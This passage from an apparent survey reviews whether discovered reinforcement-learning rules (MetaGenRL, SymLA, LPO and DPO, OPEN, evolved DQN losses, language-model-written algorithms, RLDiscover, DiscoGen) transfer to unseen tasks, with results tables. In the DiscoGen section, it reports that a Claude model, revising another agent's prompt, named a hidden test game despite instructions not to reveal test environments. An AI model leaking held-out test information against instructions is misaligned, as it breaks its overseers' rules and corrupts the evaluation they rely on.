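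Kirsch and colleagues discovered rules on simulated control tasks, then trained new agents for a million steps. HalfCheetah and Hopper are running and hopping robots in the MuJoCo simulator, and LunarLander comes from a different suite. DDPG, in the last column, is a hand-designed algorithm that adjusts the policy directly to raise the critic's estimates.

| Test task | Discovery tasks | MetaGenRL | RL² | EPG | PPO | DDPG |
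|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander (seen) | HalfCheetah, LunarLander | 258 | 283 | −707 | 187 | 288 |
| Hopper (unseen) | HalfCheetah, LunarLander | 2,363 | 5 | 8 | 1,894 | 2,718 |
| HalfCheetah (unseen) | Hopper, LunarLander | 4,160 | – | – | 1,455 | 8,315 |
| LunarLander (unseen) | HalfCheetah, Hopper | 18 | −479 | −540 | 187 | 288 |

RL² nearly matched DDPG on a task it had trained on but scored almost nothing on Hopper. MetaGenRL beat PPO on both unseen MuJoCo tasks. EPG's scores are weak evidence about transfer because it also failed on its own discovery tasks, even with a billion steps of experience. The dashes also result from structure, because HalfCheetah has more inputs or actions than the other two tasks, and neither RL² nor EPG could handle them. MetaGenRL processes the components of an action one at a time and averages the results, so it can handle actions with any number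 of components.

The rule transferred poorly to LunarLander. Some agents got stuck early, as they sometimes did even when LunarLander was the discovery task. Kirsch and colleagues suspect that the rule had lost its ability to train inexperienced agents, because most agents in the later part of discovery were already competent.

A single discovery task could be enough for transfer. The rule from LunarLander alone scored 2,717 on Hopper and 4,366 on HalfCheetah, but the rule from Hopper alone scored −62 on LunarLander. Adding tasks brought no clear benefit. With four discovery tasks and twice as many agents, the score on unseen Hopper was 2,452, hardly better than with two, and the score on unseen LunarLander fell from 18 to −148. They suggest this may be because a rule without observations cannot easily tell environments apart, and so cannot treat them differently, or because the settings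 needed more tuning.

Much of the transfer depends on the part of the rule that people designed. When Kirsch and colleagues withheld the value estimates from the rule, agents made no meaningful progress on HalfCheetah, even though it was one of the tasks used to discover the rule.

### Symmetries in black-box rules

MetaGenRL differs from RL² in many ways at once, so the comparison between them does not show which restriction matters. Kirsch, Flennerhag and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning*, identified three properties that rules based on backpropagation usually have and RL² lacks:

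- The same learning rule applies to every connection in the agent's network.
- The rule works with any number of inputs, actions and connections.
- Reordering the inputs or actions makes no difference to how well the agent learns.

They illustrate the third with a two-armed bandit whose first arm is nearly always better during discovery. An RL²-style network will learn to pull the first arm regardless of the rewards. A symmetric rule cannot favour an arm for being first, so it must learn from the rewards.

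They then built these properties into a black-box system, SymLA, which does not use backpropagation in the agent. A small LSTM replaces each connection in a neural network. In simplified form, the memory h of the connection between input a and output b changes by

$$h_{ab} \leftarrow f_\theta\big(h_{ab},\, \overrightarrow{m}_a,\, \overleftarrow{m}_b,\, r\big)$$

where the two m's are signals arriving from the input and output sides and r is the reward. Every connection has its own memory but uses the same function f_θ, so swapping two inputs merely swaps the memories that build up. An extra input needs more copies of the LSTM but no new parameters. After discovery on bandits with eight arms, SymLA did as well on twelve arms as it did after discovery on twelve.

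Kirsch and colleagues ran the same tests on an ordinary recurrent network like RL² to see what happens without the symmetries. On three classic control tasks, the two did about equally well as long as the observations and actions kept their order. When the order changed, SymLA still did well and the ordinary network failed. In a grid world, both learned to collect hearts worth +1 and avoid traps worth −1. When the researchers swapped the rewards, the ordinary network went on collecting hearts, while SymLA's agents learned to collect traps.

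The symmetries had a drawback in the original grid world. The ordinary network collected hearts from the first episode, whereas SymLA's agents started near zero and had to learn which object was which in every lifetime.

SymLA also transferred from a grid world to CartPole, a pole-balancing task, and the ordinary network did not. Symmetry alone was not enough, because grid-world observations are zeros and ones while CartPole's vary continuously. The experimenters therefore had to scramble the observations with a new random transformation in every discovery lifetime. They also gave the grid world frequent rewards to make it easier to learn.

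The ordinary network lacks all three symmetries, so these experiments do not isolate the effect of any one of them. One result suggests that variety in the training tasks can replace symmetry. SymLA had no advantage on bandits where either arm was equally likely to be the better one during discovery. The training set already contained both orders, so favouring one would not have helped the ordinary network. Covering every order becomes impractical with larger tasks. CartPole's four observations and two actions have 48 possible orders, while ten observations and ten actions have about 13 trillion.

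### Learned Policy Optimisation

Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022), in *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, restricted the search to algorithms that have a mathematical guarantee. The guarantee comes from *Mirror Learning* (Kuba, Schroeder de Witt and Foerster, 2022), a framework that covers PPO and many other algorithms. Each update replaces the old policy π_k with the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A_{\pi_k}(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathfrak{D}_{\pi_k}(\pi|s)\big]$$

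The first term is the new policy's expected advantage, meaning how much better its actions are than the old policy's average. The second is the drift function 𝔇, which penalises moving away from the old policy. It must meet three conditions:

1. It is never negative.
2. It is zero if the policy does not change.
3. Its gradient is also zero at that point.

An unchanged policy has zero advantage and zero penalty, so the best new policy must score at least zero. Because the penalty cannot be negative, that policy's expected advantage cannot be negative either, so it is no worse than the old one. The third condition makes the penalty flat around the old policy, so it cannot cancel out the gain from a small first step towards a better one. Under all three conditions, returns never fall and converge to the optimum.

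Learned Policy Optimisation (LPO) learns only the drift function. Its network receives eight inputs computed from the advantage A and r, the ratio of the new probability of the chosen action to the old one. If that probability rises from 0.2 to 0.3, r is 1.5. Four of the inputs are 1 − r, log r and the square of each, and the other four are the same terms multiplied by A.

All eight inputs are zero when r = 1, meaning the policy has not changed. Lu and colleagues left out the biases, the constants that neural networks normally add at each layer, so the output is also zero when all the inputs are. They then subtract a millionth and apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so the penalty is never negative. At r = 1 the ReLU's input is −0.000001, so it returns zero. It also returns zero for ratios very close to 1, which makes the penalty flat there. Every setting of the network's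 weights therefore satisfies all three conditions, and the search cannot leave the guaranteed family. According to Jackson and colleagues' explanation of the construction, an extra input would preserve the guarantee as long as it too was multiplied by 1 − r or log r.

The guarantee is weaker in practice because it assumes exact advantages and an exact maximisation at every update. Real agents estimate advantages from samples and approximate the maximisation with a few gradient steps. The guarantee also covers PPO, so it cannot explain why one member of the family would learn faster than another.

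Lu and colleagues discovered LPO on a single task, the ant in the Brax physics simulator. Without retuning, it beat PPO on most of the other Brax tasks they tried, even though those tasks used different numbers of steps and updates. They also ran it on MinAtar, where agents press buttons instead of controlling joints, but did not specifically claim that it beat PPO there. They warn that LPO may have adapted to details of the PPO program it was built on.

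LPO also had a head start because its network began with PPO's drift function and learned a correction to it. A second version, LPO-Zero, started from scratch with a larger network and several Brax tasks for discovery. It did much worse than LPO, even though it ran on 350 TPUs for two days and LPO ran on four GPUs for the same time. More training might have closed the gap, but the guarantee and the wider set of tasks did not make up for starting without PPO's drift function.

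The learned drift function was simple enough for Lu and colleagues to write a formula that imitates it, with α = 2 and β = 0.6:

$$f(r,A) = \begin{cases} \mathrm{ReLU}\big((r-1)A - \alpha\tanh((r-1)A/\alpha)\big) & A \ge 0\\ \mathrm{ReLU}\big(A\log r - \beta\tanh(A\log r/\beta)\big) & A < 0\end{cases}$$

They call the result Discovered Policy Optimisation (DPO), and it matched LPO on the Brax tasks. DPO differs from PPO in how it treats actions whose probability has already changed. For an action with an advantage of 1, PPO with a clipping range of 0.2 stops raising the probability once r passes 1.2. DPO still raises it with 94% of the original strength at r = 1.5, and with 42% at r = 3. For an action with an advantage of −1, PPO stops lowering the probability once r falls below 0.8, whereas DPO starts to raise it again below about 0.56, so agents keep trying actions that currently look poor.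 Nothing in this rule is specific to ants or joints, which makes its transfer to other robots less surprising.

### An optimiser with more inputs

Goldie, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Can Learned Optimization Make Reinforcement Learning Less Difficult?*, kept PPO's objective and learned the optimiser, which turns the objective's gradient into changes to the agent's weights. Their method, OPEN, replaces Adam, the usual hand-designed optimiser, with a small recurrent network that processes every weight separately.

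Besides the gradient, its running averages and the weight's current value, OPEN receives four features based on known difficulties of reinforcement learning. Two are the fraction of the agent's lifetime that has passed and the fraction of the updates completed on the current batch. The third is how deep in the network the weight lies. The fourth is dormancy, which is a neuron's average activity divided by the average for its layer. A neuron with a value near zero contributes almost nothing, and such neurons tend to stay inactive, which leaves the agent less able to learn. For each weight i, OPEN returns three numbers, m, e and δ, and calculates

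$$\hat{u}_i = \alpha_1 m_i\, e^{\alpha_2 e_i} + \alpha_3\, \delta_i\, \epsilon$$

The α's are small constants and ε is random noise. The first term is an ordinary update. The second, which applies only to the policy network, moves the weight at random by an amount that OPEN controls. This can revive a dormant neuron even when its gradient is zero, and can make the agent explore. Finally, OPEN subtracts the average update from each update for stability.

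Goldie and colleagues discovered OPEN on random grid worlds, using evolution strategies and agents with 16 neurons per layer. They tested it on three of LPG's grid-world designs and three mazes from outside the training distribution, with agents of 8 to 128 neurons per layer. OPEN beat Adam at every combination of environment and agent size, although they had tuned Adam on the same grid worlds. On Craftax-Classic, a fast version of the survival game Crafter, OPEN did much better than Adam with grid-world settings and only slightly worse than Adam tuned on Craftax-Classic itself. Moving from grid worlds to Craftax-Classic is a larger change of environment than LPO's move from one Brax robot to another. However, the evidence comes from a single discovery run, and much of the performance throughout came from PPO's hand-designed objective.

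The OPEN paper attributes the optimiser's success to its greater flexibility. On four MinAtar games, OPEN was the only learned optimiser that beat Adam overall. A version with only gradients and their running averages as inputs did worse, and so did Optim4RL, whose form stays close to Adam's. In a separate test on a shortened Breakout, removing dormancy from the inputs sharply reduced the return. But all these comparisons used the same environments as discovery. The transfer tests compared OPEN only with Adam, so they do not show that the extra inputs helped it transfer.

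OPEN also has the restrictions that matter for the eastward maze, since it never receives observations, actions or rewards. Its extra inputs are proportions, such as "halfway through training", which mean much the same in a grid world and in Craftax-Classic. OPEN took about one GPU-month to discover, whereas VeLO, a learned optimiser from ordinary machine learning, took about 4,000 TPU-months and still performs poorly in reinforcement learning.

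### What restriction costs

MetaGenRL and LPO each needed only one discovery task to beat PPO on other tasks. The in-context learner that Wang and colleagues trained on generated tasks has few built-in restrictions, and it improved greatly when the number of training tasks rose from 1,000 to 10,000. The test tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but these results are consistent with the idea that built-in structure can substitute for variety in the training tasks. So are the results of RL², which did well on LunarLander after training on it but failed on unseen Hopper.

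The clearest drawback of built-in structure appears in MetaGenRL's results. DDPG scored 8,315 on HalfCheetah, about twice as much as any rule MetaGenRL discovered. DDPG differentiates through the critic, while MetaGenRL treats value estimates as fixed numbers, so its search could not have found DDPG, the best algorithm available. Kirsch and colleagues imposed this restriction deliberately, to stop the search from simply copying DDPG.

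A rule that receives no observations probably also explores less well, since it cannot easily direct agents to unfamiliar places. Kirsch and colleagues suggest giving MetaGenRL access to observations so that it could learn a form of curiosity, but that would also let it recognise its training environments. OPEN's learned noise partly avoids this trade-off. In DeepSea, where the gradient leads agents away from the distant reward, versions of OPEN with learned noise did better on large grids than versions without it. The noise also grew with the size of the grid, although OPEN never received the size as an input. On small grids, the noise slightly lowered returns, perhaps because agents kept exploring after they had found the reward.

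Loosening the restrictions does not guarantee a better rule either. RL² could represent the Gittins strategy but did not find it, and LPO-Zero could have found something like LPO but had not done so when training stopped. A larger space contains better rules, but it also contains more rules that fit only the training tasks, and the search can use only those tasks to distinguish them.

None of these studies varied both the rule's structure and its training environments in the same experiment. An experimenter could train an RL²-style network, a symmetric version of it and an LPG-style rule on 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 levels from one generator, then test all three on the same tasks from outside that generator. If the RL²-style network caught up with the other two as the number of levels grew, the number at which it did so would show how many training levels the built-in structure can replace.

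## Do rules written as program code transfer better than neural networks?

A discovered rule can also be a formula or a short program. One reason to expect such a rule to transfer is that a few lines of code have less room than thousands of network weights to store peculiarities of the training tasks. Another is that most searches over code start from an algorithm such as DQN or PPO, which people have already tested on many tasks. A rule that stays close to its starting algorithm will probably keep working where that algorithm does.

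### Loss functions evolved from DQN

In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021), Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues searched over loss functions written as computation graphs, whose nodes are basic operations such as adding two numbers or taking the larger one. Their search altered graphs at random, trained agents with the resulting losses, and kept the graphs whose agents did best. The training tasks were classic control problems, such as CartPole, and small grid worlds, none of which used images.

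Starting from scratch, the search rediscovered temporal-difference learning, the standard form of bootstrapping. Starting from DQN, it produced two new rules. The simpler one, DQNReg, minimises

$$L = \delta^2 + 0.1\,Q(s_t,a_t), \qquad \delta = Q(s_t,a_t) - \big(r_t + \gamma \max_a Q_{\text{target}}(s_{t+1},a)\big)$$

where Q is the agent's estimate of an action's value and Q_target is an older copy of its estimates. DQN minimises δ² alone. The extra term penalises high estimates, so for a fixed target the loss is lowest when the estimate is 0.05 below it. With γ = 0.99, these reductions can build up through bootstrapping to about 5. This counteracts a known weakness of DQN, which takes the largest of several noisy estimates and therefore tends to overestimate. The second rule, DQNClipped, is more complicated but also holds high estimates down.

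Co-Reyes and colleagues then trained agents with DQNReg on four Atari games:

| Game | DQN | Double DQN | DQNReg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | 1,364.5 | 734.7 | 2,390.4 |
| Bowling | 50.4 | 68.1 | 80.5 |
| Boxing | 88.0 | 91.6 | 100.0 |
| Road Runner | 39,544 | 44,127 | 65,516 |

The baseline scores come from earlier papers, so training details may differ, but a rule evolved without images did very well on games played from the screen. Much of that performance must come from DQN, which already worked on Atari because its designers had developed it there. The search added one penalty term to it. That term may not suit every task, because its coefficient is fixed at 0.1. If all rewards were a thousand times smaller, the same penalty would distort the value estimates a thousand times as much relative to their size.

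### Networks, formulas and language-model proposals

Co-Reyes and colleagues did not compare their formulas with neural rules. Goldie and colleagues made that comparison in 2025, using LPG, LPO (which learns PPO's penalty on policy changes) and three learned optimisers. Two of these were versions of OPEN, one with a memory and one without. The third, called No Features, received only the weights, their gradients and running averages of the gradients. They obtained each rule in up to five ways:

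- **Neural network.** Evolution strategies, or meta-gradients in the case of LPG, train a network in the usual way.
- **Same-size copy.** A second network of the same size learns to reproduce the first one's outputs, a process called distillation.
- **Smaller copy.** The second network has layers half as wide.
- **Symbolic copy.** An evolutionary search looks for a formula whose outputs are as close as possible to the network's.
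- **Language-model proposal.** OpenAI's o3-mini starts from a known algorithm, receives the scores of earlier attempts and writes new code.

Most of the rules were discovered twice, once on the simulated Ant robot and once on four MinAtar games. They were then tested on the MinAtar games, four simulated robots, CartPole and Craftax-Classic, excluding any environments used for training. LPG was instead discovered on grid worlds and tested on MinAtar, and the version of OPEN with a memory was an existing rule discovered on MinAtar.

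| Rule | Language-model proposal | Symbolic copy | Same-size copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPO | Worst in training, best outside | About as good as the network | About as good, with a gain outside after MinAtar |
| No Features | Best in training and outside | Poor | No remedy when the original network failed |
| OPEN without memory | Failed | Failed | Small gain outside after MinAtar |
| OPEN with memory | Better outside than the network | Not attempted | Poor |
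| LPG | Not attempted | Not attempted | Higher average outside, but within the uncertainty |

Most of the successful proposals closely resembled well-known algorithms. Those for LPO resembled each other and PPO. The best proposal for OPEN with memory appeared early in the search and was very similar to Adam, the starting point. It used the extra inputs only to give different layers different learning rates, and later proposals that used more of these inputs did much worse. Goldie and colleagues describe the neural version as effective but overfitted, and the proposal as simpler and more general.

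Starting from plain gradient descent, the language model failed on OPEN without memory. The prompt explained all the inputs and gave their shapes and ranges, but many of the proposed programs crashed, and none made good use of the inputs. The symbolic search also failed on this version of OPEN, settling on formulas that returned almost the same value whatever the input. Symbolic search quickly gets harder as the number of inputs grows. LPG has 19 inputs, so a formula that used 20 steps at a time would need 380 variables, and this was not attempted.

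Same-size copies sometimes transferred slightly better than the originals. A copy learns from artificial inputs and may smooth out details that the original had fitted to its training tasks. Smaller copies were less useful overall because they risked larger losses. Neither size worked for OPEN with memory. That rule runs for an agent's whole lifetime, possibly tens of thousands of updates, but the copies had learned from sequences of only 20 or 100.

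The symbolic copies are the most direct test of whether simplicity helps a rule transfer, because each formula imitates an existing network and differs from it mainly in form. If being a formula helped, the copies should have done better than the networks outside the training environments. For LPO, the formula did about as well as the network copies. For the optimisers it did worse, and some formulas discovered on MinAtar returned invalid numbers in new environments. Those failures are weak evidence about whether simplicity helps, since the formulas had not imitated the networks well. But the LPO result shows no advantage for a formula over a network that computes nearly the same thing.

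### A head start and a tuned learning rate

The proposals had an advantage unrelated to their form, because Goldie and colleagues tuned the starting algorithm's learning rate separately in every environment, including the test environments, and the proposals used those rates. On the Hopper robot, for example, a proposal derived from gradient descent used a rate that suited gradient descent on Hopper. Goldie and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to learning a little from the test environments. A user who is able to do some tuning would do the same, but the tuning makes the comparison with a neural optimiser less fair.

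It is harder to tell how much starting from a known algorithm helps. For LPO, the neural version also started near PPO, but the language model's proposals still transferred better. How far a search moves from its starting point may therefore matter as much as where it starts. Language-model searches typically test tens of algorithms, far fewer than evolution strategies do, so they can adapt less to the training tasks. That would explain why the LPO proposals scored worse in training and better elsewhere.

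Each combination of rule, method and training set also had only one discovery run, and a second conversation with the language model might have produced a quite different program. The plots divide all scores by the neural rule's average, so they show whether a proposal beats the network. A program identical to PPO could do that even if nothing new had been discovered.

### A search that forbids the standard mechanisms

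In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) tried to find update rules that differ from familiar algorithms. They had language models write complete update rules but barred actor-critic designs, bootstrapped value targets and temporal-difference errors. The search produced each new program by rewriting one component of an earlier program or by combining two programs, preferably ones that scored well and had dissimilar code.

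The researchers trained agents with every candidate on CartPole, MountainCar, Acrobot, LunarLander and HalfCheetah, using five seeds each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best rules from two runs with GPT-5.2 scored between 0.65 and 0.69. Two runs with Claude 4.5 Opus reached 0.37 to 0.47, and they dropped those rules.

The two remaining rules both learn a model of the environment. CG-FPD uses the model to plan a few steps ahead, then trains the policy to imitate the plans. DF-CWP-CP improves the policy by differentiating through short simulated sequences. The table compares their scores on the five tasks that the search did not use with those of PPO, A2C and SAC (soft actor-critic), a hand-designed algorithm for continuous control. Higher scores are better.

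| Unseen task | PPO | A2C | SAC | CG-FPD | DF-CWP-CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −3.15 | −6.48 | −2.05 | −2.67 | −5.43 |
| Swimmer | 95.0 | 49.1 | 87.8 | 247.5 | 219.8 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Walker2d | 3,163 | 802 | 4,595 | 1,604 | 1,298 |
| Pusher | −25.5 | −32.4 | −25.5 | −27.2 | −39.9 |

CG-FPD beat PPO on two of these tasks, lost on two and tied on one, the same record it had on the five tasks used in the search. DF-CWP-CP beat PPO on three of the search tasks but only one of the unseen tasks. Both rules did very well on Swimmer and poorly on Walker2d, where CG-FPD's agents scored about half as much as PPO's. Five tasks per group are too few to establish how much performance either rule lost on new tasks.

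The test also favoured the new rules. Sygkounas and colleagues tuned the rules' internal coefficients after the search, using ranges generated by a language model, and reported the best result for each environment. All the scores, including the baselines', come from the best checkpoint of each run. This helps unstable rules most, and agents trained with the new rules often reached a high score and then lost it.

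These results show that rules written as code can transfer to some new tasks without the core of PPO or DQN. The rules still use established ideas, such as planning with a learned model and imitating a planner, and Sygkounas and colleagues describe them as new combinations of existing mechanisms. When they added a conventional value estimate to CG-FPD, its results varied less between seeds, but its best scores fell on all three reported tasks, including from 241 to 195 on LunarLander.

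### Gains on one task and on others

In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach and let a language model improve working versions of SAC, PPO and DQN. The model could rewrite five components: the observation encoder, the value target, the value loss, the policy loss and any exploration bonus. It first changed one component at a time and later several together. Most searches were for a single task, so the direct results show how well a program can be fitted to that task.

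Each search was limited to 240 programs. Li and colleagues trained one agent per valid program for 50,000 steps, gave the more promising programs longer runs, and trained the last five for a million steps with three seeds. This took about 87 GPU-hours per search, compared with an estimated 1,330 to train every candidate fully.

The searches improved average return on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm, with median gains of 39.8% for SAC, 83.6% for PPO and 32.1% for DQN. Some of the largest gains are unreliable. On a robot task that involves picking up an object, average return rose 141-fold, but one of the three agents scored 2,887 and the other two scored below 4.

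Much of the median gain for SAC also came from a weak starting point. On nine locomotion tasks, Li and colleagues repeated the search, starting from open-source versions of SAC, most of which were stronger than their own version. Average return still rose on every task, but the median gain was only 2.6%, and six of the nine gains were smaller than the combined variation between seeds.

None of these figures measures transfer. The transfer test used four SAC programs, each evolved on one locomotion task, to train agents on the other eight. Scores in the table run from 0 to roughly 1. The last column, calculated from the paper's averages, compares the same results with the open-source versions.

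| Program evolved on | Other tasks where it beat their own SAC | Average change in score | Other tasks where it beat open-source SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 7 of 8 | +0.157 | 3 of 8 |
| Walker-walk | 7 of 8 | +0.097 | 3 of 8 |
| Quadruped-walk | 6 of 8 | +0.083 | 2 of 8 |
| Walker2d | 2 of 8 | −0.134 | 2 of 8 |

Three of the four programs improved the same SAC implementation on most tasks they had never been fitted to, so they clearly carried over useful changes. Together, the four programs won 22 of 32 comparisons with that implementation, but only 10 against the open-source versions. On HalfCheetah, the best of the four scored about 7,400, compared with 11,002 for open-source SAC. Some of that gap may come from parts of the implementation that the search could not change. Even so, a user who already had an open-source version would usually have done worse by switching to one of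 the programs.

The Walker2d program shows that readable code can overfit badly. On Quadruped-walk, its agents scored 0.669 below the baseline of 0.932. Li and colleagues blame thresholds written as fixed numbers of steps, and recommend schedules based on the fraction of training completed. But every agent in this test trained for a million steps, so a threshold written as a fraction would have triggered at the same step. The thresholds probably failed because agents on different tasks reach the same stage of learning at different times, which a fraction would not fix. A later search found a better Walker2d program, but Li and colleagues did not test its transfer.

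They also found that simple transformations of each observation transferred well, but running statistics of the observations did not. On the robot-arm and driving tasks, the evolved programs rewrote observations as geometric features specific to the task. Like a neural rule that receives observations, such a program can fit its training task too closely. None of the four programs in the transfer test had evolved on those tasks.

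The most widespread change was to replace the squared error for value estimates with a loss that grows more slowly for large errors. The search made this change in 16 of the 17 best SAC programs, all five PPO programs and three of the four DQN programs. It limits the damage from one badly wrong bootstrapped target, which can arise in almost any task. Such losses were already familiar, and early versions of DQN used one. A change that independent searches keep finding is less likely to be specific to one task, although a language model may also suggest it repeatedly because it is common in published code.

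### Hiding the test environments from the discoverer

A language-model agent can run experiments, edit files and decide what to submit, which gives it more ways to fit its program to the environments it knows about. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoGen, which tests such agents more strictly. DiscoGen first creates only the training environments. After the agent submits its code, DiscoGen creates the test environments and overwrites every file except those the agent was allowed to change.

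DiscoGen covers 14 areas of machine learning, five of them related to reinforcement learning. It can generate about 99 billion tasks, but this number overstates their variety. For an area with m editable components, d environments or datasets and b variants of the code, the number of tasks is usually

$$N = 6b\,(2^m - 1)(3^d - 2^{d+1} + 1)$$

The last bracket is the number of ways to assign each environment to training, testing or neither, with at least one for training and one for testing. The factor of 6 is three goals times two kinds of starting code. For off-policy reinforcement learning, m = 7, d = 4 and b = 1, which gives 38,100 tasks from only four MinAtar games.

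DiscoBench is a fixed selection of these tasks. Goldie and colleagues used it to compare three open language models with the standard implementations. They report Elo ratings, which summarise how often one competitor beats another. A lead of 400 points corresponds to winning about 91% of the time. These are the ratings when each model kept trying until it had three working programs per task:

| | Training environments | Test environments |
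|---|---|---|
| Standard implementation | 1,080 | 1,153 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1,049 | 998 |
| Devstral 2 | 986 | 954 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 885 | 894 |

On the training environments, DeepSeek's programs did almost as well as the standard ones, which would win about 54% of comparisons. On the hidden environments, the standard programs would win about 71%. Part of the agents' apparent skill was therefore specific to the environments they had experimented on. Goldie and colleagues single out two programs that transferred especially well. They note that neither had been the best in training, and that the programs that did best in training generally transferred badly.

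The ratings pool all the areas, so they do not show how large the drop is for reinforcement learning alone. In DiscoBench's on-policy reinforcement learning task, the agents develop their code on MinAtar's Breakout and Freeway, and the hidden games are Asterix and Space Invaders from the same suite. That is a much smaller shift than going from grid worlds to Atari. The three language models are also well behind the best models of late 2026, so the ratings do not establish a limit on what language models can discover.

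Some failures were specific to code and could not occur in quite the same way in a neural rule with a fixed interface. Programs often crashed because of syntax errors, or because the agent had hard-coded the dimensions of the training data, which did not match those of the new data.

### Do more tasks make a better discoverer?

Goldie and colleagues also tested whether it matters how many tasks are used to revise the discovering agent's prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised a DeepSeek agent's prompt 30 times, based on how the agent's programs performed in both training and test environments. The 30 revisions drew on 1, 5, 10 or 30 different tasks. The researchers then rated the resulting programs on DiscoBench, in ten areas that the revisions could draw on and four held-out areas.

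| Tasks used to revise the prompt | Familiar areas, training | Familiar areas, test | Held-out areas, training | Held-out areas, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 955 | 965 | 979 | 983 |
| 5 | 1,063 | 978 | 985 | 994 |
| 10 | 935 | 991 | 1,031 | 1,000 |
| 30 | 1,047 | 1,067 | 1,005 | 1,024 |

Ratings on the test environments rose with every increase in the number of tasks, including in the held-out areas, while ratings on the training environments followed no clear pattern. The number of revisions was always the same, so the improvement did not come from extra revisions. The gain in held-out areas was small, though, since a lead of 41 points means winning about 56% of the time, and the uncertainty ranges for 1 and 30 tasks overlap slightly.

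The prompts suggest why more tasks helped. The prompt from a single task was full of target scores for Breakout and specified how much those scores should vary between runs. It also mentioned Asterix, one of DiscoBench's hidden games, although the instructions had told Claude not to reveal test environments. The prompt from 30 tasks gave broader advice about machine learning, so a prompt can overfit as well as the rule.

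### Simplicity or ancestry?

DiscoGen tests the effect of the starting point fairly directly, because an agent can begin with either working code or empty functions. With DeepSeek-V3.2, 92.4% of attempts that began from standard code produced a working program, compared with 75.4% of those that began from empty functions. Programs that began from standard code had an Elo rating of 1,101, compared with 899 for the others, so they would win about three-quarters of comparisons. Many of them stayed close to the original code. Both conditions produce code, so the difference cannot come from using code instead of a network.

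Starting from an existing algorithm helps neural rules too. LPO, which started from PPO's penalty, did much better than LPO-Zero, which started without it. The symbolic copies, meanwhile, gained little or nothing from being formulas. The starting point is therefore a better-supported explanation than the code format for why code rules transfer.

But starting from a good algorithm does not guarantee transfer. All four programs in the RLDiscover test descended from SAC, and one of them did badly on most new tasks. A search can still add parts that are specific to the training task, even if they are only a few fixed numbers in a short program. Simplicity probably helps in a more limited way, by making such additions easier for people to find and remove. Similarly, when a search on the Ant robot gained only 1.4%, Li and colleagues read the program, saw that three of its five components had not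 changed, and concluded that the search had explored too little. Starting again from a better version of SAC raised the gain to 27.3%.

Staying close to a tested algorithm also limits the possible gain. A program that differs from PPO by one small term will usually work where PPO works but will seldom do much better. To show that good transfer comes from the discovered changes rather than the original algorithm, a study has to compare the new program with the original, equally well implemented and tuned, on tasks that the search never used. In the tests that come closest to this, the RLDiscover programs did worse than open-source SAC in 22 of 32 comparisons, and the programs on DiscoBench had lower ratings than the standard implementations.
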